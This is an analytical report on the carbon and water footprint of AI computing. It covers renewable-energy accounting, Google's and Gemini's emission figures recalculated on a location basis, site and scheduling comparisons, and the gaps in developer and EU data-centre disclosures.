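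As of late 2026, annual matching is still allowed. The working group planned to meet in September to look for a compromise, which the independent board would have to approve. In July, Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported plans for a second consultation later in the year and a final standard in 2027. But the GHG Protocol does not expect to publish a draft of its consolidated corporate standard for consultation until the second quarter of 2027, so a final version that year looks optimistic. The organisation is also merging its rules with an ISO standard, which could easily cause further delay.

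The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which sets standards for companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now. But its new rules will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*. A company could still claim a 100% annual match, but readers could also see its hourly match.

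### Do the purchases lead to new clean power?

Neither kind of matching measures how much a purchase reduces emissions. Suppose the contract in the solar example made it possible to build the farm, and each kWh from the farm replaces gas power that would have emitted 400 grams. The farm then avoids 480 tonnes, as much as the job's location-based emissions, even though other customers use more than half of its output. If the farm would have existed anyway, the contract avoids no emissions. If the grid already has more solar power at midday than it can use, even a new farm avoids much less.

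A PPA with a new plant is more likely to reduce emissions than a certificate bought separately from an old plant that would probably have run anyway. Developers need a reliable income to borrow money for construction, and a 15- or 20-year contract provides that income. S&P Global credits Google with helping to finance dozens of projects in this way.

Google's contracts differ in whether they add clean power to the grid. It has agreed to buy 615 megawatts for 25 years from the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa, which is due to restart in 2029. If the contract makes the restart possible, it adds clean power. Google has also signed a 20-year contract for 670 megawatts from two hydroelectric plants in Pennsylvania that have operated for decades. That contract may help pay to maintain them, but it mainly gives Google the right to claim electricity that other customers were already using.

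Even a new plant might have found another buyer for its electricity without the company's contract. A former Schneider Electric executive told Trellis that demand from data centre companies is raising the price of wind and solar contracts. When developers have plenty of customers, a project is less likely to depend on any single contract, although higher prices should encourage more projects.

The disagreement over hourly matching is largely about these effects. STX Group's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 revision* (2026) says one side wants strict rules that direct money to the times and places where the grid most needs clean power. A solar-heavy grid, for example, would gain more from a battery or a geothermal plant than from another solar farm. The other side expects such rules to make clean power so expensive and complicated to buy that companies buy less of it.

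Gavin McCormick of WattTime, a non-profit that estimates grid emissions, favours a third approach called consequential accounting. It would credit companies for the emissions their investments avoid, including investments in wind and solar farms on coal-heavy grids where they have no operations. This approach comes closest to measuring a company's effect on the climate, and it may well be cheaper per tonne. But it requires estimating what would have happened without the investment, and estimates of marginal emissions are uncertain. A credit for a solar farm on another continent also does not reflect the electricity a data centre uses, so the figure would work better alongside location-based emissions than as a replacement for them.

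### Google's figures for 2025

Google's electricity use rose by 37% in 2025 while its operational emissions fell by 2%, according to *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026). Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, presents this as proof that the company can grow without increasing its carbon footprint. A footnote defines operational emissions as scope 1 plus market-based scope 2, so the 2% fall includes credit for Google's clean-energy contracts.

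Location-based emissions almost certainly rose by more than a third. Dividing the 15.1 million tonnes for 2025 by total electricity use of 43.6 TWh gives about 347 g/kWh. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives 345 g/kWh for 2024. The grids were therefore about as carbon-intensive as before, while electricity use rose by 37%.

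| Year | Location-based | Market-based | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 366 g/kWh | 135 g/kWh | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 345 g/kWh | 94 g/kWh | 3.7 |
| 2025 | about 347 g/kWh | about 65 g/kWh | 5.4 |

The effect of the contracts also depends heavily on the region:

| Region | Location-based (million tonnes) | Market-based (million tonnes) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 11.67 | 0.78 | 93% |
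| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 1.10 | 0.13 | 88% |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.01 | 89% |
| Asia Pacific | 2.25 | 1.88 | 16% |
| Total | 15.15 | 2.82 | 81% |

Asia Pacific accounts for 15% of the location-based emissions but two-thirds of the market-based ones. Google has data centres in Singapore, Taiwan and Japan, where land for wind and solar farms is scarce. Google's *2023 Environmental Report* (2023) explains that the company compensates by buying surplus renewable power in places like Europe. That surplus counts towards its global 100% match, but under the GHG Protocol it can't reduce the emissions reported for Asia, so Google still reports 2.8 million tonnes.

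The 100% figure also includes more than Google's own purchases. Ernst & Young's report defines it as electricity from contracts and on-site generation plus the renewable electricity already in the grids where Google operates, totalled over a year. Hourly matching is a goal Google has not reached, although New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026) describes the match as hourly. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* (2026) gives the goal as carbon-free electricity in every hour and every region by 2030. S&P Global puts the carbon-free share at Google's data centres at 65% in 2025, down from 66% in 2024, and at only 13% in Asia Pacific.

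The 65% carbon-free share can be used to roughly check the market-based total. Google's data centres used 42 TWh, so about 14.7 TWh was not carbon-free. If efficient gas plants emitting 370 g/kWh had supplied all of it, emissions would have been 5.4 million tonnes, nearly twice the market-based figure. Any coal in the mix would raise the total.

The Kairos Fellowship, a US non-profit, made a similar criticism of Google's previous report. Computer Weekly quotes its claim that Google showed a 12% fall in data centre emissions only by using market-based figures, which the group says hide the company's real emissions. The criticism of the headline figure is fair, but Google also publishes the location-based totals in its data tables.

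Google's contracts may reduce future emissions more than these figures indicate. In 2025 it signed agreements for over 12 gigawatts of new clean capacity, which Brandt says could supply a country the size of Greece. Greece uses about 48 TWh a year, more than Google used in 2025. Most of that capacity has not been built yet, and Google notes that developers may change or cancel projects.

Amazon also matched its global energy use with clean power, but its emissions still rose (Holder, 2026, *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power*). Google's record looks better mainly because its headline figure covers only operations. Its overall emissions rose by 18%, largely because of chip and server manufacturing (Axios, 2026, *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring*). Clean-energy contracts for a company's own sites don't reduce emissions from its suppliers' factories.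 Amazon's match also doesn't indicate its location-based emissions. A company that uses 40 TWh on grids averaging 350 g/kWh has location-based emissions of 14 million tonnes, however many certificates it buys.

### The Gemini prompt

Elsworth and colleagues at Google estimate that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, emitted 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water. These are some of the best estimates any AI company has published for its own service, because they are based on power measurements from the machines that answer real users.

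The electricity figure is fairly complete. AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, and the processors and memory around them used 0.06. Idle machines that Google keeps ready for sudden demand added 0.02, and building overhead added another 0.02. The researchers calculated the overhead from the PUE of each data centre campus, which averaged 1.09 across the fleet. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres would have given 0.10 watt-hours. The estimate leaves out training, users' own devices and the networks outside Google's data centres.

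The carbon and water figures have narrower boundaries. For carbon, Elsworth and colleagues used Google's market-based average for 2024, 94 g/kWh, and added 0.010 grams for scope 1 emissions and for manufacturing the hardware. For water, they multiplied server electricity by a company-wide WUE of 1.15 litres per kWh. They correctly excluded building overhead from that calculation, but also excluded all the water that power plants consume.

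Recalculating both figures takes two substitutions. The first is Google's location-based average for the same year, 345 g/kWh:

0.00024 kWh × 345 g/kWh = 0.083 g

The second is an off-site water factor. Elsworth and colleagues don't give one, so this calculation uses the US average of 3.14 litres per kWh from Li and colleagues, and applies it to facility electricity:

0.00024 kWh × 3.14 L/kWh = 0.00075 L, or 0.75 mL

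| Quantity per median prompt | Published | Location-based, with off-site water |
|---|---|---|
| Facility electricity | 0.24 Wh | 0.24 Wh |
| Carbon from electricity | 0.023 g | 0.083 g |
| Carbon from hardware and scope 1 | 0.010 g | 0.010 g |
| Total carbon | 0.03 g | 0.09 g |
| On-site water | 0.26 mL | 0.26 mL |
| Off-site water | Not counted | 0.75 mL |
| Total water | 0.26 mL | 1.0 mL |

Carbon roughly triples and water roughly quadruples. The carbon result is more reliable because both averages come from Google. The water result depends on assuming that Gemini runs on a typical US grid, and on how the off-site factor accounts for reservoirs. Total water use would be 0.7 millilitres with ITIF's factor of 1.8 litres per kWh, which covers only thermal plants, and 1.3 millilitres with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's factor of 4.35.

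A person who sent 100 median prompts a day for a year would still cause only about 3.4 kilograms of emissions and consume 37 litres of water. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts Google handles would not give Gemini's total impact, because a small share of long or inefficient prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy.

Comparisons with other estimates also depend on whether off-site water is counted. Elsworth and colleagues compare their 0.26 millilitres for a Gemini prompt with up to 50 millilitres from Li and colleagues, which includes off-site water. At the US average, Li and colleagues estimate 17 millilitres for GPT-3, of which 2 are on site. A Gemini prompt therefore uses about an eighth as much water on site and about a seventeenth as much in total. The difference is still large, but far smaller than in the published comparison, and most of it comes from a much lower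 estimate of electricity use.

Google also says that the median prompt's total carbon footprint fell by a factor of 44 in a year. Almost all of that came from greater efficiency, which cut electricity per prompt by a factor of 33. The contracts account for a smaller part. Market-based emissions from electricity fell more than electricity use did, by a factor of 47, because Google's market-based carbon intensity also dropped from 135 to 94 g/kWh. Using the location-based intensity, which fell only from 366 to 345 g/kWh, the factor would have been about 35.

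## The same workload at different sites

The reference job uses 1 GWh of server electricity wherever it runs. Across sites in Texas, Washington State, Arizona, Sweden and India, it would emit between 7 and about 1,000 tonnes of carbon and consume between 1.9 and 11.9 million litres of water. The job would emit the least carbon in Sweden, but it would consume nearly four times as much water there as in Texas, where water consumption is lowest. The emissions figures are location-based, so clean-energy contracts don't affect them.

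### Five sites

The PUE and WUE values are for Microsoft's data centres, because Microsoft is one of the few companies that publish both by location. Its values for Texas, Washington, Arizona and Sweden are undated, but they match the 2023 values in Li and colleagues' table of GPT-3's water use. The projected figures for India and all the off-site water factors come from that table.

The carbon intensities cover only direct emissions from power plants. Morrison and colleagues took the Texas value from Austin's city utility. For Sweden, *GreenDirector* (Iglesias Blanco, Heredia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nordic grids averaged less than 6 g/kWh in the year to June 2026.

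The other three figures, for Washington, Arizona and India, are rough estimates rounded to one significant figure. They assume 380 g/kWh for gas and 900 g/kWh for coal. Washington gets about a sixth of its electricity from gas and a few per cent from coal. Arizona gets just under half from gas and about an eighth from coal, and India gets about three-quarters from coal.

| Site | PUE (2023) | WUE, L/kWh (2023) | Off-site water factor, L/kWh (2020) | Carbon intensity, kg/kWh | Basis of carbon figure |
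|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1.29 | 0.332 | Austin's utility, 2023 |
| Washington | 1.15 | 0.95 | 9.50 | 0.1 | Estimate from recent mix |
| Arizona | 1.18 | 1.63 | 4.96 | 0.3 | Estimate from recent mix |
| Sweden | 1.16 | 0.09 | 6.02 | 0.006 | Nordic upper value, 2025–26 |
| India | 1.43 | 0 | 3.45 | 0.7 | Estimate from coal share |

The two formulas are simple to calculate for a 1 GWh job, because one kilogram per kWh equals 1,000 tonnes per GWh and one litre per kWh equals one million litres per GWh.

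| Site | Carbon (tonnes) | Water (million litres) |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1.28 × 332 = 425 | 0.25 + 1.28 × 1.29 = 1.9 |
| Washington | 1.15 × 100 = 115 | 0.95 + 1.15 × 9.50 = 11.9 |
| Arizona | 1.18 × 300 = 354 | 1.63 + 1.18 × 4.96 = 7.5 |
| Sweden | 1.16 × 6 = 7 | 0.09 + 1.16 × 6.02 = 7.1 |
| India | 1.43 × 700 = 1,001 | 0 + 1.43 × 3.45 = 4.9 |

The job would emit about 140 times as much carbon in India as in Sweden. Using life-cycle values would lower that ratio to about 80, mainly because they roughly double the Swedish figure. The order of Texas and Arizona is uncertain. They would tie if Arizona's true carbon intensity were 0.36, a fifth above the estimate.

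Some of the efficiency figures are also out of date or disputed. *Spatio-Temporal Shifting to Reduce Carbon, Water, and Land Use Footprints* (Attenni, Moawad and colleagues, 2025) gives Microsoft's Texas region a WUE of 1.82, citing the company's sustainability reports, compared with 0.25 in the table. With that value and the paper's PUE of 1.307, the job would consume 3.5 million litres in Texas, nearly double the figure above but still the lowest of the five.

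In Arizona, a 23% improvement like the one Priest and Solomon report for Phoenix would cut WUE from 1.63 to 1.26. The total there would fall to 7.1 million litres, about the same as Sweden's.

The Indian PUE looks realistic, since AWS (2026) reports 1.43 for Hyderabad and 1.40 for Mumbai in 2025. The zero WUE is harder to confirm because AWS gives no water figure for either city. Microsoft's average WUE for Asia Pacific rose from 0.03 to 0.25 in the year to June 2025. If the Indian site matched that average, its total would rise only from 4.9 to 5.2 million litres. The choice of operator also makes little difference in Sweden, where AWS's 2025 figures for Stockholm (a PUE of 1.09 and a WUE of 0.02) would lower the total from 7.1 to 6.6 million litres.

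### Changing one factor at a time

Changing one factor at a time at the Texas site to its lowest and highest values in the table shows how much each factor matters.

| Factor changed | Range | Carbon (tonnes) | Water (million litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.15 to 1.43 | 382 to 475 | 1.7 to 2.1 |
| WUE | 0 to 1.63 | 425 | 1.6 to 3.3 |
| Off-site water factor | 1.29 to 9.50 | 425 | 1.9 to 12.4 |
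| Carbon intensity | 0.006 to 0.7 | 8 to 896 | 1.9 |

Carbon intensity changes the job's emissions by a factor of more than 100, while PUE changes them by about a quarter. For water, the off-site factor has the largest effect. Lei and colleagues also found that it had a larger effect than the choice of cooling system. WUE matters most on a grid that uses little water. Raising WUE from the lowest value to the highest doubles the Texas total, but eliminating on-site water use in Washington would save only 8%.

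In practice these factors don't change independently, since PUE and WUE both depend on the cooling system, and carbon intensity and the off-site water factor both depend on the mix of power plants. It is therefore more realistic to swap the whole building or the whole grid:

| Building | Grid | Carbon (tonnes) | Water (million litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Texas | 425 | 1.9 |
| Sweden | Texas | 385 | 1.6 |
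| Texas | Sweden | 8 | 8.0 |
| Sweden | Sweden | 7 | 7.1 |

Replacing the Texas building with the Swedish one cuts carbon emissions by 9% and water consumption by 17%. Connecting the Texas building to the Swedish grid cuts carbon emissions by 98% and quadruples water consumption.

### Low carbon and high water

Sweden and Washington rely heavily on hydropower, which gives them the lowest emissions of the five sites but also the highest off-site water factors. Moving the job from Texas to Sweden would avoid 418 tonnes of carbon but consume another 5.2 million litres of water, or about 12 litres for each kilogram of carbon avoided. For a move from Texas to Washington, the figure would be about 32 litres. Moving the job from India to Texas would reduce both carbon emissions and water use, because India's coal plants emit a lot of carbon and its grid has a higher water factor than Texas's.

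This conflict comes mainly from hydropower. Replacing coal with wind lowers both the carbon intensity and the water intensity of a grid. Li and colleagues found that US grid regions with low carbon intensity did not reliably have low water intensity. Over five days in Virginia in April 2022, the correlation between the two was 0.06, so the hours with the lowest-carbon electricity were not usually those with the lowest water use.

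The Swedish water figure could be much higher. Iglesias Blanco and colleagues give values of up to 29 litres per kWh for Nordic grids, which would raise the job's water consumption to 34 million litres. When they weight each litre by local scarcity, the Nordic values fall to almost zero, while dry countries such as Spain and Turkey have some of the highest in Europe. Sweden's high water total is a weak reason to avoid running the job there, because water is abundant in the Nordic countries and reservoir evaporation hardly depends on electricity demand. Washington's water total deserves more attention. *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025) lists the state among the ten in the US with the most severe water scarcity.

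### Two clusters for the OLMo models

The 2025 study by Morrison and colleagues is close to a natural experiment. The team trained its 13-billion-parameter model on Augusta, a cluster in Iowa, and ran everything else on Jupiter, a cluster in Texas. Both clusters used servers with eight H100s each.

| | Texas (Jupiter) | Iowa (Augusta) |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.12 |
| Carbon intensity | 0.332 kg/kWh | 0.352 kg/kWh |
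| Off-site water factor | 1.29 L/kWh | 3.10 L/kWh |
| Carbon per server kWh | 0.398 kg | 0.394 kg |
| Water per server kWh, assuming none on site | 1.55 L | 3.47 L |

The Iowa building is more efficient, but its grid is slightly more carbon-intensive, so the reference job would emit almost the same amount at both sites, 398 tonnes in Texas and 394 in Iowa. It would consume 2.2 times as much water in Iowa.

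The published totals for model development show the same pattern. They work out to 0.24 kg of carbon per GPU-hour for both the 7-billion-parameter models in Texas and the 13-billion-parameter model in Iowa, but 0.94 litres of water per GPU-hour in Texas and 2.10 in Iowa. These figures count only the GPUs' electricity. Dividing by the megawatt-hours in the same table would give a misleading Iowa-to-Texas water ratio of 2.7, because the Texas electricity total seems to include the building's overhead and the Iowa total does not.

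The near-tie on carbon depends on the PUE and carbon intensity assumed. Jupiter's PUE varies between 1.1 and 1.2 depending on how busy it is, and at 1.1 the Texas job would emit 365 tonnes. The Iowa carbon intensity is a state average. If we instead used the 478 g/kWh that Patterson and colleagues gave for Google's Iowa data centre in 2020, the Iowa job's emissions would rise to 535 tonnes.

The assumption that cooling uses no water on site probably does not hold for Iowa. Morrison and colleagues justify it by saying that "our data center" uses closed-loop cooling without evaporation. Their later paper on Olmo 3 shows that this describes Jupiter, which the company Cirrascale hosts. Augusta runs on Google Cloud, and Google's Iowa campus evaporates large amounts of water for cooling.

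If the Iowa site matched Google's company-wide WUE of 1.15, the job would consume 4.6 million litres there, three times the Texas figure. With the WUE of 0.14 that Microsoft lists for its Iowa data centres, it would consume 3.6 million litres, 2.3 times the Texas figure. Iowa would use more water in either case, but the published ratio of 2.2 is probably too low.

### The Frontier figures for Olmo 3

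For Olmo 3's data generation on Frontier, the supercomputer in Tennessee, Morrison and colleagues published estimates of 675 tonnes of carbon and 2.62 million litres of water. They list their site factors as values for the Texas cluster and don't say which ones they used for Frontier. Their results can be reproduced exactly with the Texas values:

4,866,064 GPU-hours × 0.2 kW × 1.74 × 1.2 = 2.03 million kWh

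2.03 million kWh × 0.332 kg/kWh = 675 tonnes

2.03 million kWh × 1.29 L/kWh = 2.62 million litres

The match on both carbon and water leaves little doubt that the published figures describe Frontier's work as if it had run in Texas.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which runs Frontier, has reported a PUE of about 1.03 for it. Warm water carries the heat from the chips to cooling towers, which evaporate water. Frontier's electricity comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority, whose supply is mostly nuclear and gas, with some coal and hydropower. A carbon intensity of 0.3 kg/kWh is a reasonable round figure for that mix.

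A rough estimate of water use can take the off-site factor for neighbouring Georgia, 2.31 litres per kWh, and assume that evaporation removes all the heat, at 1.5 litres per kWh. The servers use 1.69 GWh of electricity if the same factor of 1.74 for equipment other than GPUs applies.

| | Published | Rough estimate for Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Facility electricity | 2.03 GWh | 1.74 GWh |
| Carbon | 675 tonnes | 520 tonnes |
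| On-site water | 0 | 2.5 million litres |
| Off-site water | 2.6 million litres | 4.0 million litres |
| Total water | 2.6 million litres | 6.6 million litres |

Carbon emissions would fall by about a quarter and water use would rise to two and a half times the published figure. For the whole Olmo 3 project, carbon would fall by less than 4%, from 4,251 tonnes to about 4,100, while water would rise by a quarter, from 15.9 to about 19.8 million litres. The estimate could easily be wrong by a third or more, especially for water. Even so, Morrison and colleagues' claim that all of the project's operational water use came from power generation is very unlikely to be true for the work on Frontier.

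### Where to put America's AI servers

Xiao and colleagues, a team led from Cornell University, studied how much location matters for all AI servers in the United States between 2024 and 2030. They projected how many servers manufacturers could build from the capacity for an advanced chip-packaging process that the best AI chips need. They then estimated the servers' electricity use from measurements of how much power servers draw when idle and busy. Finally, they assigned the servers to states in proportion to the floor area of large data centres that companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft own or are building.

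A model estimated each state's PUE and WUE from the local climate and the physics of cooling. The team didn't know which cooling systems the sites use, so it averaged the best and worst results. A second model projected how the power plants on each grid would change, along with the resulting carbon intensity and off-site water factor.

In the central scenario, AI servers use 174 TWh a year on average, emit 26.8 million tonnes of carbon and consume 860 billion litres of water. Power plants account for 71% of the water. Across the five scenarios, annual emissions range from 24 to 44 million tonnes and water consumption from 731 to 1,125 billion litres.

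The team then moved the servers on paper. Concentrating them in the best or worst quarter of locations, instead of following today's pattern, had these effects:

| Choice | Carbon | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Best quarter of locations | −49% | −52% |
| Worst quarter of locations | +90% | +354% |

The worst locations emit 3.7 times as much carbon as the best and use 9.5 times as much water. Over the seven years, good siting would cut carbon emissions by 92 million tonnes out of about 188 million, while the best cooling and server management would cut them by 21 million. Of the 6,000 billion litres of water used, siting would save about 3,100 billion and better management 1,900 billion.

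Choosing locations only to minimise carbon emissions increased water consumption, because it placed servers on hydropower grids on the West Coast and in New England. Choosing them only to minimise water consumption reduced both water consumption and emissions. After also considering water scarcity and the potential for new wind and solar power, the team recommends Texas, Montana, Nebraska and South Dakota. Texas looks better here than in the five-site comparison partly because the model includes the wind and solar farms that companies may build there by 2030.

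These ranges show how much difference location could make in principle. No company could put all its servers in a quarter of the country. Texas would need to supply another 74 to 178 TWh a year, compared with its current renewable generation of 139 TWh. Montana, Nebraska and South Dakota have few data centres and may need better network connections.

The carbon totals may also be too low. In the central scenario they imply an average of 154 g/kWh, less than half the current Texas figure. The grid projections assume support for clean energy under the Inflation Reduction Act, and Congress cut back much of that support in 2025.

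### Scheduling for carbon and water

Companies with data centres in several places can choose where to send each job. Attenni and colleagues simulated this for two kinds of cloud computing. In one, users sent 100,000 requests a day to run short pieces of code in Microsoft's regions in Sweden, Texas, Iowa and Virginia. In the other, 50,000 data-processing jobs over a week could run in AWS regions in Virginia, California, Frankfurt, London and Stockholm. The simulation gave the scheduler each region's PUE and WUE and a slightly inaccurate forecast of its electricity mix.

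Moving the short requests to minimise carbon reduced emissions by about 85% but raised water consumption by about 40%. Moving them to minimise water roughly halved water consumption but raised carbon emissions by about 125%. The water result depends on the disputed WUE of 1.82 for Texas. The scheduler sent most requests to Iowa when minimising water, but it might well have chosen Texas if the test had used the older value of 0.25.

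Moving the data-processing jobs between regions gave a 20% to 45% cut in whichever impact the scheduler was minimising. Delaying jobs by up to 48 hours without moving them gave a cut of only 6% to 12%. Doing both cut carbon by 55% according to the paper's detailed results, although its abstract gives 45%.

Iglesias Blanco and colleagues built a scheduler that chooses sites using a combined score for carbon and scarcity-weighted water. The score weights carbon at 71% and water at 29%, based on a European Commission report on environmental footprints. They replayed 133,631 scientific computing jobs on sites in France, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. Compared with choosing sites at random, the scheduler cut carbon by 42.8%, from 20.0 to 11.4 kg, but raised scarcity-weighted water by 55.6%. It sent nearly two-thirds of the jobs to France, where electricity is low in carbon but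 the weighted water impact was higher.

The weighted water total rose by only about two litres for the entire set of jobs, from 3.5 to 5.4, because none of the four countries' electricity supplies puts much pressure on scarce water. Saving 8.5 kg of carbon seems worth that increase. In a drier region, the same percentage increase could be a real problem.

The choice of site can depend on the weights given to carbon and water. A Spanish site had a carbon intensity of 94 g/kWh, about half the 175 g/kWh of a Slovak site, but the Slovak site scored better because water is scarcer in Spain. An operator that cared more about carbon could reasonably choose the Spanish site.

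The team also tried the scheduler on real work for a neutrino research project. It delivered 49.5% more computing per kilogram of carbon than random ordering had in a separate five-day period. The workload, available machines and electricity mix differed between the two periods, so the scheduler may not account for all of the improvement.

The best time of day can also differ for carbon and water. In Spain, average carbon intensity falls from 122 g/kWh in the evening to 61 g/kWh around midday, when solar power displaces gas. Solar power also displaces hydropower, which reduces water consumption at power plants. But Li and colleagues point out that cooling systems often evaporate more water in the heat of the day. Midday is therefore a good time to run a flexible job at a dry-cooled site in Spain. At a site with cooling towers, the operator would need to check whether the extra evaporation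 outweighs the water saved at power plants. Iglesias Blanco and colleagues exclude on-site water, so their score can't be used for this comparison.

None of these tests covers a large AI training run. The cloud simulations used ordinary processors, and the scientific jobs each ran on a single processor core. The savings from differences between grids should still apply to AI, because they depend on the power plants, not the chips. Dodge and colleagues found that delaying the start of a long run saves very little.

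### What limits moving work

Latency, the delay before a response arrives, matters for some AI services but hardly at all for training, where no user is waiting. Sending a request across an ocean and back adds roughly a tenth of a second. That could spoil a voice conversation, but a user waiting 20 seconds for a long written answer wouldn't notice. The chips working on one training run usually need to be close together, so an operator has to move the whole job to another site rather than part of it.

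Moving the data takes electricity and money. Attenni and colleagues assume 0.06 kWh per gigabyte. At that rate, sending 100 terabytes of training data to another site would use 6,000 kWh, or 0.6% of the reference job's server electricity. That is a trivial share for a long training run but not for short jobs that process a lot of data. In their simulation, transfers caused up to 13% of carbon emissions when the scheduler resent the data for every move, and about 7% when it kept copies. A simpler scheduler that ignored the transfers did worse than leaving every job where it started.

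Laws on privacy and data sovereignty can rule out a move. A hospital may have to keep patient records in its own country, and a government may require its contractors to keep data within its borders. The simulations don't include such rules, so they overstate the savings for workloads that are subject to them. Public web text is usually easier to move, though some training data comes with contracts that restrict where a company can store it.

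For AI, free capacity is probably the tightest limit. Attenni and colleagues assume that every region always has room, which is reasonable for ordinary cloud servers but much less so for large clusters of the newest chips. Iglesias Blanco and colleagues included capacity limits in their replay. The carbon advantage was greatest in the first four hours and shrank once the French site filled up and jobs went elsewhere. They also warn that many schedulers using the same signal would send work to the same places and reduce the differences they were trying to exploit.

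Moving a job to a full data centre can displace another user's job. Suppose the reference job moves from Texas to Sweden and takes the place of an equally large job, which then runs in Texas. The first company can report a fall from 425 to 7 tonnes, but the two jobs together still emit 432 tonnes. Even if the Swedish site had idle chips, the actual saving would depend on marginal emissions and could be well below 418 tonnes.

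## What is disclosed now and what the law requires

Estimating the impact of training an AI model requires the amount of computing used, which the developer knows, and the site's PUE, WUE and electricity supply, which the data centre operator knows. Some developers publish GPU-hours and some operators publish site figures, but the two rarely cover the same training job. Olmo 3 is a partial exception, because Morrison and colleagues obtained both for their Texas cluster.

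### What developers and operators publish

Meta publishes more than most large developers. For Llama 4, released in April 2025, it lists GPU-hours, location-based emissions of 1,999 tonnes and market-based emissions of zero. Dividing the location-based figure by the 5.2 GWh calculated earlier from the chips' rated power gives 387 grams of CO2 equivalent per kWh. This number combines PUE and carbon intensity, and a reader can't separate them or tell where the training took place. It is close to the US average of 385 g/kWh that Meta used in its first LLaMA paper, so Meta may have used a national average again.

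OpenAI disclosed only the training time for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, which took 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours. At the rate Latif and colleagues measured on their H100 server, that is about 2.1 GWh of server electricity. With the site factors in the previous section, the same training would emit about 15 tonnes in Sweden or 2,100 in India. OpenAI and Anthropic published long reports on testing and safety for their main commercial models that year, GPT-5 and Claude 4, but no figures for training compute or energy.

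In July 2025 the French developer Mistral published the environmental impact of its model Mistral Large 2. Training and 18 months of use came to 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water. Mistral did not publish the electricity use or the site, so nobody outside the company can recalculate these totals for another location.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard led by Stanford researchers, rates how much companies disclose about their flagship models. In the December 2025 edition, ten of the thirteen companies disclosed nothing about energy, carbon or water: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Google and Mistral are on this list despite the studies they published in 2025, presumably because Google's study covered a chat service and Mistral's covered an older model. The average score for all kinds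 of disclosure fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers also changed some criteria between the two editions.

Operators disclose more about their buildings, and Microsoft and AWS publish figures for individual regions. But cloud companies don't usually reveal which customers' models were trained at which site.

### Reporting under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive

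The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires member states to make data centres publish information about their energy use and sustainability if their computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kW. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) set up a European database and specified what operators must report to it, including a site's total electricity, server electricity, water input, reused heat and renewable energy. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due every May.

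Most operators did not comply at first. About 770 sites reported in the first round, 36% of those eligible, according to *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026). That implies about 2,100 eligible sites. The European Commission considered only 80% of the data accurate and reliable. If errors are equally common at large and small sites, the database has reliable figures for fewer than 30% of eligible data centres.

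It's unclear whether compliance has improved since the first round, when 770 sites reported. Mereu (2026), in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, gives 770 as the number of sites that must report, and cites a Commission official who said that only half of them did so in 2026. That would be 385 sites, a sharp fall. But the official may have meant half of all eligible sites, which would be about 1,070, a clear improvement.

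### The dispute over confidentiality

The public sees only national and EU-wide figures from the database. Article 5 of the 2024 regulation requires the Commission and member states to keep all information about individual data centres confidential.

Schmidt and Joyner traced the origin of this clause for Investigate Europe, a journalism cooperative that worked with the Guardian, Le Monde and other media. In its first draft, in December 2023, the Commission proposed to publish the data in aggregated form. In early 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, suggested identical wording for a new article that would make all information on individual sites confidential. The final text, in March 2024, included their wording almost word for word.

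The first draft already limited what the Commission would publish, so the change mainly affected requests for information. Without the clause, a resident or journalist could at least have asked for one site's figures and made the authorities justify a refusal. *Copy, paste, govern*, a joint analysis by AlgorithmWatch and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, says the companies wanted to prevent this. It quotes DigitalEurope's concern about "reactive data publication in response to access requests from competitors and NGOs". In early 2025, a senior Commission official reminded national authorities that they too had to keep the figures confidential.

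Microsoft told Schmidt and Joyner that it supports greater transparency and is taking further steps towards it "while protecting confidential business information". DigitalEurope did not respond. A Commission spokesperson acknowledged using parts of the industry proposals but denied that they had changed the substance of the law, saying the first draft had also aimed to protect business secrets (The Star's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026)). People close to the matter told Schmidt and Joyner that the Commission also fears operators would stop reporting if it published each site's data. Some might, but almost two-thirds of eligible sites had already ignored the legal requirement to report, even with confidentiality guaranteed.

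Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could breach EU transparency rules and, of particular concern, the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argued that authorities should decide case by case what is commercially sensitive. AlgorithmWatch adds that the directive makes publication the default, with an exception for business secrets, and that the implementing regulation reverses this. These arguments are persuasive against a blanket clause, but they would still let an operator withhold a particular figure if it could show that publishing it would do harm.

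In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause, according to *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026). The Commission was already revising the regulation to introduce a public label for data centres. Its March draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (European Commission, 2026), kept everything confidential except the information on the label, as it appears there.

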